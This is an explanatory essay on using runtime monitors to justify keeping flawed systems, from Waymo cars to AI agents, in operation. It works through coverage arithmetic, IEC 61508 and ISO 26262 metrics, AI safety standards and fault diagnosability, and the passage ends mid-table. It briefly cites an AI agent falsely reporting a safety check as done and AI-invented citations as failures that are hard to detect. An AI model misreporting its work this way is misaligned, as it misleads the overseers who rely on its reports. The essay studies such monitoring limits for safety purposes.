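# Runtime monitoring as grounds for keeping AI systems in operation when some of their failures cannot be observed

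## How monitoring is used to justify keeping a system in operation

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it operates, so that a person or a machine can step in when something goes wrong. Nuclear plants and aircraft have long depended on it, and operators of driverless cars, clinical models, language models and AI agents now do too. Operators often use monitoring to justify keeping a system running when they know or suspect that it has flaws and cannot remove them all. They argue that a monitor will catch the system's failures. This argument requires much more than a good monitor, and it is especially hard to support when some failures do not affect anything the monitor measures.

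In the autumn of 2025, for example, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in Texas. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, the problem began with a software release on 20 August. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could now wrongly compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room while the red lights were still flashing.

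Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause, and by 17 November every affected car had a fix. The fleet stayed in service in the meantime. No collision resulted, though Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations from those weeks.

### Faults, failures and alarms

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *fault* is the cause of an error, here the changed prediction software. An *error* is a wrong internal state, here the false result that the car was blocking the bus. A *failure* is the event in which the service departs from correct service, here the car driving on past the bus. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, here a school bus. *Toward Comprehensive Risk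 Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead follows an international standard that treats a fault as the manifestation of an error, which reverses the order of those two. The order fault, error, failure is more useful for monitoring because it marks a moment at which a monitor could find the error before the failure happens.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way of failing, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving into a closed freeway lane. A *dangerous failure* is one that can lead to the harm in question if nothing intervenes. A car that waits too long behind a bus after its lights have gone off has also failed, but it doesn't endanger a child.

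A *runtime monitor* is a component, program or person that watches the system in operation and can raise an alarm or trigger a response. It errs when it stays silent during a dangerous failure (a *missed failure*) or raises an alarm when nothing has failed (a *false alarm*). In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe the equivalents for AI agents as undetected high-severity actions and unnecessary overrides.

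People who monitor a system can also miss failures, even when the system refers the case to them. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

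If the car had stayed where it was, it would have been in a *safe state*, a condition in which the harm in question cannot occur. A state is safe only with respect to a particular harm, since a stationary car cannot run over a child at a bus stop but can cause a different accident on a freeway.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It breaks a large claim ("this car is safe enough for these streets") into smaller ones and supports each with tests, analysis or observation. A safety case written before deployment consists partly of predictions, which can quickly prove wrong, as the August release shows.

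### Monitoring as protection and as evidence

A monitor can serve two different purposes in a safety case, and operators do not always say which one they intend.

One use of monitoring is to prevent harm directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an unmanned aircraft that flies under AI control and counts as safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. The safety argument rests on this simpler equipment, which engineers can analyse in the ordinary way, so nobody has to understand the AI.

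Monitoring also provides evidence about whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) identify what observation in service would defeat each part of the safety case, and then monitor for that observation. In their worked example, a driverless car's object detector has passed its tests with a certain rate of missed pedestrians. The operator counts misses per 1,000 miles across the fleet and starts a review if the rate is more than 10% above the test result, if a camera has gone over six months without calibration, or if a car is running an unapproved software version. The review may find a good rebuttal, such as another sensor that covers the gap, or it may lead to a lower speed limit, a ban on driving in certain conditions or the grounding of the fleet.

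This kind of monitoring does not help a pedestrian whom the detector has already missed. Similarly, in September 2025, Waymo's field monitoring identified a car only after it had passed a school bus. Once engineers acted on that finding, it protected children at later stops.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea of a safety case that changes with operating data to Denney and colleagues. The idea has spread beyond vehicles. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) ties safety claims to live metrics for an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

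A monitor used for protection must respond quickly and correctly to each failure. One used for evidence can report late and rely on a sample, provided the sample stays representative. A monitor that catches one dangerous failure in ten protects poorly but may still provide good evidence, because a tripling of its alarms points to a tripling of failures as long as the fraction it catches has not changed. Conversely, a protective monitor can work every time and still give the operator little information about how often the system will fail. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well safety-relevant machine-learning components perform, notes that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, with no quantified confidence in a failure probability.

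### Starting and continuing

Permission to start operating a system rests on tests and predictions, while permission to continue rests on its operating record and the fact that people rely on the service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failure, if nothing else is known about it. But if conventional engineering has already given strong grounds to think the system free of faults, *n* failure-free hours make it likely to run for about another 10*n* without failure. An operator can therefore use each failure-free period to justify a longer one, a method Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. For example, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing support a first year of 100,000 hours across a small fleet, and that year, if also free of failures, supports a million hours in the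 next. A system may reasonably enter service on evidence that would not justify its whole service life, provided somebody keeps checking for failures.

Applying this argument to AI raises three problems. First, the tenfold gain depends on the kind of prior confidence that comes from understanding almost completely how a system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. Second, the record must come from the system now running. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid after a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. Waymo's cars, for example, had the feature for making way for buses before August 2025, but it malfunctioned only after the update. Third, a year counts as free of failures only if the monitor would have detected any that occurred.

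Stopping a running system causes problems that never starting it would avoid. For example, an emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant is disruptive and expensive, so designers add a separate system that intervenes to make shutdowns rarer. Such problems are a legitimate reason to hesitate before stopping, but they also give the operator a motive to interpret the system's record favorably. In Austin, Waymo had to decide whether to stop while its record was in dispute.

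Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), dated 20 November, reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed the district's school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these passes came after Waymo's 5 November letter about its software updates, and in one of the five a student was still in the road. The rollout ran until 17 November, so some of those cars may not yet have had the fix. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

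According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. If this were offered as a reason to keep operating, it would be a separate argument from monitoring, because a system with an acceptable failure rate may run whether or not anyone monitors it. Monitoring becomes relevant when the failure rate would be too high without it, or when nobody is sure what the rate is.

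In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the first known failure, in September 2025, produced no citation either.

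An operator can also stop part of a system's operation long after it was permitted to start, and let the rest continue. After seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco on 18 May 2026, the company restricted freeway driving and changed the software, then began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). By November, more such incidents had led California to bar the cars from its freeways. Waymo halted freeway driving across the country and issued another recall without yet having a remedy, according to The Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

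### What the monitor can and cannot see

A system is partly observable when the available measurements are not enough to determine its state. Some failures therefore become visible to the monitor later than others, and some may never become visible.

Some failures are visible immediately. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop for a flooded stretch of road, and the company tightened its bad-weather restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

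Other failures are noticed only later. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. A false reference looks like a real one until somebody looks it up, and by then the client may have the report.

Some failures never appear in the monitored data. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss driverless cars in which a safety program checks the planned movements against the same model of the surroundings that the driving software uses. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the model contains no pedestrian, and the safety program's readings are the same as on an empty road. This is an *unobservable failure*, meaning that the monitor's measurements are the same as they would be without it.

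Whether a failure can be observed always depends on the monitor. The police learned of the violations in Austin from cameras on the buses, Education Week (2026) reported, and NHTSA's original investigation began with media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Such outside observers are useful, but an operator can seldom count on having one at every stop.

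### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the case for keeping a flawed system running because someone or something is watching it needs six premises.

1. The monitor detects enough of the dangerous failure rate, where "enough" depends on the numerical target for the use in question. If this is false, too many dangerous failures go ahead without an alarm.
2. Other means limit the failures that the monitor does not detect. If this is false, those failures go on at an unknown rate behind a clean record.
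3. An alarm leads to a safe outcome in time. If this is false, the monitor merely documents the harm.
4. The monitor does not fail together with the system. If this is false, the monitor tends to be blind on the very occasions that call for it.
5. The measured figures hold for the system now running. If this is false, the evidence describes some earlier system, or one that existed only in the test.
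6. A rule, whether the operator's own or a legal one, says when operation must end. If this is false, bad news from the monitor can pile up without ever changing the decision.

A strong premise does not make up for a weak one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, argues that detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes too late to intervene safely. It asks designers to give every monitored condition a signal, a threshold, a required response with a deadline, and an authority responsible for resolving the event. Even when a monitor meets all of these requirements, the second premise needs support from other evidence, because the monitor's own data cannot show how many failures it misses.

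## How much of the failure rate must be detected

A monitor can miss some failures and still make a system safe enough. How many it may miss depends on how often the system fails dangerously and how many dangerous failures the operator can tolerate.

### The basic requirement

*Coverage* is the probability that a monitor detects a dangerous failure, given that one occurs. The *residual failure rate* is the rate of dangerous failures that remains after monitoring and response. If every alarm leads to safety, only the missed failures remain:

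residual failure rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − coverage)

This must not exceed the tolerable rate, so

coverage ≥ 1 − (tolerable rate ÷ dangerous failure rate)

Suppose a company's AI agent takes a million actions a month and one in 10,000 is a dangerous error, such as deleting a customer's records. That makes 100 dangerous errors a month. If the company can tolerate one a month, coverage must be at least 1 − 1/100, or 99%.

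Small changes in coverage have large effects when coverage is close to 100%. A drop from 99% to 95% raises the number of undetected errors from one a month to five. The required coverage also depends on how much the company uses the agent and how reliable the agent is. If the company runs the agent ten times as much and still tolerates only one dangerous error a month, the monitor must detect 99.9% of dangerous errors. If the developer instead makes the agent ten times as reliable, 90% is enough. If the agent makes only one dangerous error in a million actions, the company meets its target without a monitor.

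To use the formula, the operator has to know how often the system fails, including failures nobody noticed. The operator cannot get this number from the monitor's alarms. If 99 alarms a month turn out to be correct, the agent may be making 100 dangerous errors, of which the monitor misses one, or 198, of which it misses 99.

The formula also assumes that every alarm prevents harm. *Effective coverage*, which drops this assumption, is the probability that, when a dangerous failure occurs, the monitor detects it and the response prevents harm. If the company's staff stop only 95% of the errors they receive alarms about, 99% coverage gives effective coverage of about 94%, and six harmful errors a month remain.

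Safety engineers use the same arithmetic for emergency equipment. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives an example in which a fire breaks out once every 20 years. The fire pump fails to start 2% of the time and has a further 3% chance of breaking down during a three-hour fire. About 5% of fires therefore go on burning, or one every 400 years.

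### Frequency and severity

Counting failure modes can make a monitor seem much better than it is. Suppose the agent can go dangerously wrong in ten ways and the monitor always detects nine of them. It detects 90% of the modes, but if the tenth, say reporting a safety check as done when it is not, causes 60% of the dangerous errors, it detects only 40% of those errors. A monitor that detected only the tenth mode would detect 60%.

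Coverage is the sum, over all failure modes, of each mode's share of dangerous failures multiplied by the fraction of that mode the monitor detects. If an unobservable mode causes 2% of dangerous failures, coverage cannot exceed 98%, however well the monitor detects the others. A company that needs 99% coverage must therefore show that its unobservable modes together cause no more than 1% of dangerous failures, and it cannot use the monitor to count those failures.

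Coverage gives all dangerous failures the same weight, however much harm they do. Suppose that 95 of the agent's 100 dangerous errors are faulty edits that each take an hour to undo, while five are deletions that each take 100 hours. Together they take 595 hours a month to undo. A monitor that catches all the faulty edits but none of the deletions has 95% coverage but saves only 16% of those hours, while one that catches only the deletions has 5% coverage and saves 84%.

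An operator can weight coverage by severity in this way, but the result depends on how many small harms the operator counts as equal to a large one. Few people would accept any number of faulty edits as equal to a death. Setting a separate tolerable rate for each kind of harm is usually clearer. If the company can tolerate one deletion a year, and the agent would otherwise make 60, the monitor must detect at least 98.3% of deletions, but it may not need to detect any faulty edits.

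Safety engineers similarly set the target according to severity. The NTNU notes multiply an event's frequency by its severity and require enough protection to keep the product below a limit, for example ten deaths per 100 million hours of exposure.

### How coverage limits redundancy

An operator may try to make up for a weak monitor by adding a backup system. But the backup usually helps only if something detects that the main system has failed. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider included this dependence in their 1969 reliability models of self-repairing computers. They defined coverage as the probability that a computer recovers, given that a fault has occurred, so it is a form of effective coverage.

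Suppose two units each fail independently with probability 0.001 during a mission. With perfect detection, the pair fails only if both units fail, which has probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that detection works 99% of the time, and that an undetected fault in either unit brings down the pair because the system goes on using the faulty output. The probability of such a fault is about 2 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the probability of a double failure. Detection would have to work more than 99.95% of the time for double failures to be the more likely cause of failure.

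Adding a third unit under the same assumptions raises the total chance of failure from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that all three fail is only 10⁻⁹, but an undetected fault can now occur in three places. Majority voting avoids part of this problem because two correct outputs outvote a wrong one, but only if the units do not make the same mistake.

Arnold extended the idea of coverage to repairable systems in 1973. Suppose each of two units fails once in 10,000 hours on average and takes ten hours to repair. With perfect detection, both are down together about once in 5 million hours. With 99% detection, the pair fails about once in 455,000 hours, or 11 times as often. The spare unit is still well worth having, but its value depends mostly on how well failures are detected.

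### What the standards require

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic standard for electronic safety equipment. It covers *safety functions*, such as a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that together shut off a pipeline before it bursts. Each function has to meet a *safety integrity level* (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability. The target depends on how often the function has to act, as the NTNU notes set out:

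| Level | Probability of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These targets are strict by the standards of AI agents. One harmful error a month is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, well over 100 times the SIL 1 limit of one in about 11 years. To bring 100 dangerous errors a month down to that limit, a monitor would need coverage of about 99.993%. IEC 61508 mainly addresses harm to people and the environment, so a company can reasonably accept more failures when the harm is a lost file.

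Meeting the target failure rate is not enough. The standard also limits the level that a design can claim, according to how its hardware responds to faults. IEC (1999) set out the method in the final draft of the first edition. Engineers list the ways in which each component can fail, estimate the rate of each, and sort the failures into safe ones, dangerous ones that automatic self-tests detect, and dangerous ones that the self-tests miss. They then calculate two fractions:

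diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous rate ÷ total dangerous rate

safe failure fraction = (safe rate + detected dangerous rate) ÷ total failure rate

*Diagnostic coverage* is coverage, as defined above, of faults in the safety equipment. It is used to calculate the failure rate. The limits on design are based on the *safe failure fraction* and on *fault tolerance*, the number of faults the equipment can have and still perform its function. Two sensors have a fault tolerance of 1 if either can trigger the shutdown alone, and so do three sensors if any two can trigger it.

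The limits are stricter for components that engineers understand less well. A component is *type B* if it meets at least one of three criteria:

1. The failure modes of at least one of its parts are not well defined.
2. Engineers cannot completely determine how it behaves when it has a fault.
3. There is too little dependable field data to support the claimed rates of detected and undetected dangerous failures.

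All other components are *type A*. Valves are often type A, while components with application software are often type B. The table gives the highest level that a design can claim, as reproduced by Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*:

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, fault tolerance 0 | Type A, 1 | Type A, 2 | Type B, fault tolerance 0 | Type B, 1 | Type B, 2 |
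|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

For example, a smart pressure sensor is often type B. If its safe failure fraction is 85%, a designer can claim only SIL 1 with one sensor and needs at least two for SIL 2. Below 99%, a type B component generally ranks one level lower than a type A component with the same figures. At 99% the two types rank equally, so good enough detection makes up for a poor understanding of the component. Operators who rely on a monitor to justify running a flawed AI system make a similar argument.

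When several subsystems must all work in sequence, the weakest determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of the whole. A SIL 3 brake that depends on a SIL 1 sensor gives a SIL 1 function. Two parallel channels can be rated one level above the better of them if either is sufficient on its own.

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, also sets minimum percentages, which rise with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Its *single-point fault metric* is the share of the hardware's failure rate that does not lead directly to a dangerous malfunction, because the fault is harmless on its own or a safety mechanism controls it. This share must reach 90% at ASIL B, 97% at ASIL C and 99% at ASIL D. A separate *latent-fault metric* covers faults, such as a broken monitor, that stay hidden and become dangerous only in combination with another fault. After single-point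 faults are subtracted, at least 60%, 80% and 90% of the remaining failure rate must come from faults that are not latent, at the same three levels. This second metric is useful for any runtime monitor, since a monitor that reports nothing may be broken.

ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machinery, sorts diagnostic coverage into four bands: none (below 60%), low (60% to below 90%), medium (90% to below 99%) and high (99% or more). Its strictest design category requires high coverage. Engineers average coverage across a machine's parts by weighting each part by its rate of dangerous failure, so good detection in a part that seldom fails does little to offset poor detection in one that fails often.

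### Criticism of the safe failure fraction

Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) point out in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that a manufacturer can improve a component's safe failure fraction by making the component fail more often.

Suppose a type B component fails 100 times per billion hours. Of these failures, 40 are safe, 30 are dangerous but detected, and 30 are dangerous and undetected. Its diagnostic coverage is 50% and its safe failure fraction is 70%, which qualifies it for SIL 1 on its own. If the manufacturer adds inessential features that fail harmlessly another 200 times per billion hours, the safe failure fraction rises to 90% and the component qualifies for SIL 2. It is no safer, because it still has 30 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours.

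The standard's 2010 second edition closed part of this loophole. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the new edition stressed that only failures that force a safe state, such as a needless shutdown, count as safe. Manufacturers therefore no longer benefit from adding harmless features, but they still benefit from adding needless shutdowns. Lundteigen and Rausand had proposed dividing only the rate of detected dangerous failures by the total failure rate. On that measure, the example component's score would fall from 30% to 10% after the change, penalizing the manufacturer for the extra failures.

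A percentage also does not show how many failures occur. A component with 1,000 failures per billion hours and a safe failure fraction of 90% has 100 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. Another with 100 failures per billion hours and a fraction of 80% has 20, yet it ranks lower in the table. Manufacturers may use different assumptions to calculate failure rates, so buyers cannot always compare the results.

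It is also hard to decide which tests count. Self-tests raise the safe failure fraction, unlike periodic tests, but Lundteigen and Rausand found the boundary between the two vague. They ask whether a partial valve test should count as a self-test if it is done weekly, and whether the answer changes if it is done every two months. Operators of AI agents face the same question about a nightly review of the agents' logs. The review may find many errors, but an operator who includes them in coverage is counting detections made up to a day after the error.

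There is some evidence that the thresholds influence how manufacturers present their products. To reach SIL 3 with type A valves, a plant needs three in a row if their safe failure fraction is below 60%, but only two if it is 60% or more. An article in the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a refining-industry magazine, reports that designers and manufacturers have always tried to prove a fraction of at least 60% to save the cost of the third valve.

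The safe failure fraction would be even easier to inflate for AI systems. If the agent makes 9,900 harmless errors a month as well as its 100 dangerous ones, and all the harmless errors count as safe failures, its safe failure fraction is 99% without any monitor. An operator should therefore report the share of dangerous failures that are detected and the number that are not.

The main defense of limits on design is that calculated failure rates tend to be too low. IEC acknowledged in 1999 that its limits could hold a design to a lower level than the mathematics alone would support, but justified them on the grounds that complex equipment needs a robust design. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the calculations usually include only random hardware failures and leave out software, that analysts may overlook failure modes, and that the failure data are uncertain. Requiring a second sensor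 whatever the calculation shows gives some protection against all of these errors.

This is a good argument for requiring redundancy, but it does not show that the safe failure fraction should decide how much. Lundteigen and Rausand's later paper, *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), concludes that limits on design may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures, but calls the safe failure fraction "an unnecessary concept". The 2010 edition of the standard offers an alternative, Route 2H, that sets a minimum fault tolerance without using the fraction. Designers may take this route only if they have enough failure data from users.

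### Which requirements carry over to AI

The coverage formula applies unchanged to AI systems, since its only inputs are a rate of dangerous failures and a probability of detecting them. The percentages in the standards are harder to apply because they concern a different kind of failure.

The percentage limits in IEC 61508 apply to *random hardware failures*, which occur at unpredictable times as parts wear out or degrade. The standard distinguishes these from *systematic failures*, which have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and go away only when somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the equipment. An AI model's errors are mostly systematic, because they come from its training and design and occur even on a perfect computer.

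Systematic failures can still have a rate, because the situations that trigger them arise at irregular times. But that rate depends on the surroundings as well as the system. The fault in Waymo's August 2025 software, for example, could cause a violation only when a car met a stopped school bus, so the same software would have failed much less often during the summer holidays. An operator who set the required coverage from a rate measured in July would have set it too low for September.

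The usual self-tests are also designed to detect hardware faults rather than a model's errors. IEC lists comparisons between redundant signals, checks for corrupted memory, test pulses through control paths, and checks for sensor values outside the possible range. A perception system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can pass nearly all of these, because its memory is intact and its sensor readings are normal. Comparing two different sensors might reveal the mistake, provided one of them registers the pedestrian correctly. A computer with 99% diagnostic coverage may therefore detect almost none of the errors made by the model it runs.

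Under IEC 61508, a system that depends on a large learned model is type B, because nobody has a complete list of the model's failure modes or can fully determine how it will behave when something goes wrong. Field data may also lose their value whenever the developer updates the model. The table would still allow SIL 3 for such a system on its own if its safe failure fraction were 99%. But engineers calculate that fraction from a list of failure modes and their rates, and an incomplete list is one of the reasons the system is type B. For electronic parts, the standard specifies faults that engineers must consider and the maximum coverage they may claim for each diagnostic technique, but no such agreed list exists for a language model's errors.

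An operator also cannot move to a column with more fault tolerance by running a second copy of the model. A second copy protects against a broken computer, but both copies share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Even a good result in the table would not be enough to establish the whole system's level. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a system must meet its level separately for hardware, for software and for systematic failures in general, and can claim only the lowest of the three. If the hardware reaches SIL 3 and the software only SIL 1, the whole system is SIL 1. This rule carries over well to AI because it prevents an operator from using reliable computers to support claims about an unreliable model.

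The SIL targets also mean something different for a monitor that has to make a judgment. A working pressure sensor registers every dangerous rise in pressure within its range, so engineers worry mainly that it may be broken when the rise comes. An AI monitor that reviews an agent's actions can miss a dangerous one even when it is working as designed. Its failure probability must include these misses, which will often be much more common than breakdowns.

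Many AI systems have the advantage of failing often enough for an operator to estimate the rate directly, whereas a SIL 4 function may have one dangerous failure in more than 10,000 years. If people carefully check 100,000 of the agent's actions, they should find about ten dangerous errors, which is enough for a rough estimate, subject to sampling error. The estimate covers only errors that a careful check can reveal.

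### Standards on AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have begun to address AI, mainly by describing where it may be used and what further methods it needs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses: AI inside a safety function, AI controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects against, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

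The role of diagnostic coverage depends on whether the AI model is part of the safety function. An AI model that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake is part of it, and a runtime monitor that checks the model acts as a diagnostic. If an AI model steers a machine and a conventional device cuts the power when the machine leaves its area, the device performs the safety function. IEC 61508 can then apply to the device in the usual way, though meeting the standard does not guarantee that the device responds to every dangerous failure of the AI.

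TR 5469 gives non-binding guidance, but Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that courts may treat such documents as evidence of good practice. He also argues that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly, as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. This description does not fit a controller such as the neural network that helped determine the commands to an F-15's control surfaces during NASA test flights. A wrong command from such a network may make the aircraft do something dangerous at once. Ladkin concludes that any safety function must come between the controller and the parts that carry out its commands.

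He also doubts that IEC 61508 can be applied to learned software, because the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyze. Statistical testing might in theory fill this gap, but its use for safety-related software is controversial.

A third edition of IEC 61508 will address AI explicitly. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and publication is expected in early 2027 (The 61508 Association, *Standards Development*). The draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sorts AI software into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for classes II and III, and engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap only for class II.

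The draft applies to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it states only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A large language model that performs a safety function would be hard to place in any class but III, because nobody can yet specify methods that would make its errors acceptably rare.

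The additional requirements for class II are still in development. TS 22440 covers much the same three uses as TR 5469, with details on machine learning, according to BSI, the British standards body. The third part of TS 22440, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC records. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has published ISO/PAS 8800, which includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems.

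The new edition will probably not settle the dispute over the safe failure fraction. The draft of Part 2 (IEC, 2025) keeps the fraction and the tables for type A and type B, and adds requirements for diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. The draft of Part 1 repeats the long-standing limitation that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It still lets them claim a target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such failures. Those requirements draw on industrial experience, which is much more limited for learned models than for conventional electronics.

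When nobody can bound an AI's errors in this way, the most practical option in these documents is a conventional safety function outside the AI. It works best where ordinary instruments can measure the danger directly, as with the aircraft that must stay inside a set block of airspace. Such instruments cannot detect an invented court quotation in a report or an agent's false claim to have finished a task, so a monitor has to infer these failures from something else it can measure.

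## Which failures can be inferred from what is measured

A monitor's ability to infer a failure depends first on what it measures, then on how well it uses those measurements. Engineers can often work out which failures a monitor will be able to infer before they build it. They developed the theory for machines with clearly defined parts, and a pump, a valve and a flow sensor can illustrate most of it.

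### One reading, several faults

Suppose a pump pushes cooling water through a valve to a machine, and a sensor after the valve reports either "flow" or "no flow". The pump is switched on and the controller has signaled the valve to open. If the sensor reports "no flow", the pump may have failed, the valve may be stuck closed, or the sensor may be stuck while water flows normally. The monitor can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify which part failed.

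A sensor stuck at "flow" is worse, because its reading is the same whether or not water is running. A failed pump and a closed valve are therefore unobservable, and the machine may overheat without an alarm.

Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, analyse a heating and cooling system with these parts and a pressure sensor on the pump. They list the readings for each combination of pump and valve states, and note that engineers can treat a sensor as one more component that may fail. Doing this for the flow sensor gives the following readings when the pump should be on and the valve open:

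| Condition | Flow sensor | Pressure sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Flow | Pressure |
| Pump failed | No flow | No pressure |
| Valve stuck closed | No flow | Pressure |
| Pump failed and valve stuck closed | No flow | No pressure |
| Flow sensor stuck at "no flow" | No flow | Pressure |
| Flow sensor stuck at "flow", pump failed | Flow | No pressure |
| Flow sensor stuck at "flow", valve stuck closed | Flow | Pressure |
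| Valve stuck open | Flow | Pressure |

The pressure sensor distinguishes a failed pump from a stuck valve, which the flow sensor alone cannot do. It also reveals a failed pump when the flow sensor is stuck at "flow", because water cannot flow without pressure. But it does not distinguish a valve stuck closed from a flow sensor stuck at "no flow", and if the flow sensor is stuck at "flow", a closed valve still looks like normal operation. When the pump has failed, the sensors also cannot show whether the valve is stuck, so a repair crew may find a second fault after replacing the pump.

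### Detection, isolation and estimation

*Detection* means establishing that some fault has occurred. *Isolation*, sometimes called identification, means establishing which one. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) defines the two as separate properties of a system, and both require the monitor to reach its conclusion within a limited number of events. *Estimation* means assigning a probability to each possible fault, which a monitor can do even when the readings are consistent with several possibilities.

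How much the operator needs to know about a fault depends on the planned response. If the machine shuts down after any fault, detection is enough. If the operator starts a spare pump when the pump fails but opens a bypass when the valve sticks, the monitor must isolate the fault. If shutting down is expensive and the evidence is ambiguous, the operator needs to know how likely a fault is.

### Diagnosability

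A valve stuck open gives normal readings while it is supposed to be open. If the controller signals it to close and water keeps flowing, the monitor can infer the fault. An inference may therefore depend on a whole history of commands and readings.

Sampath and colleagues formally defined this idea in 1995, according to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026). They considered *discrete-event systems*, which move from state to state in distinct steps. The monitor observes some events, such as commands and changes in readings, but not the faults. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is some number *k* such that, once *k* events have followed the fault, every history that fits the observations includes it. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) states the same condition by requiring that no history in which the fault happened more than *k* steps ago share its observations with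 a fault-free history. In a system with finitely many states, this means that a faulty history and a fault-free one cannot keep producing the same observations for ever.

The table below lists the arrows in a small state diagram for the valve. The pump and flow sensor work throughout, and each step takes one minute.

| From | Event | What the monitor observes | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, open | No command | Flow | Working, open |
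| Working, open | Command to close | Command, then no flow | Working, closed |
| Working, closed | No command | No flow | Working, closed |
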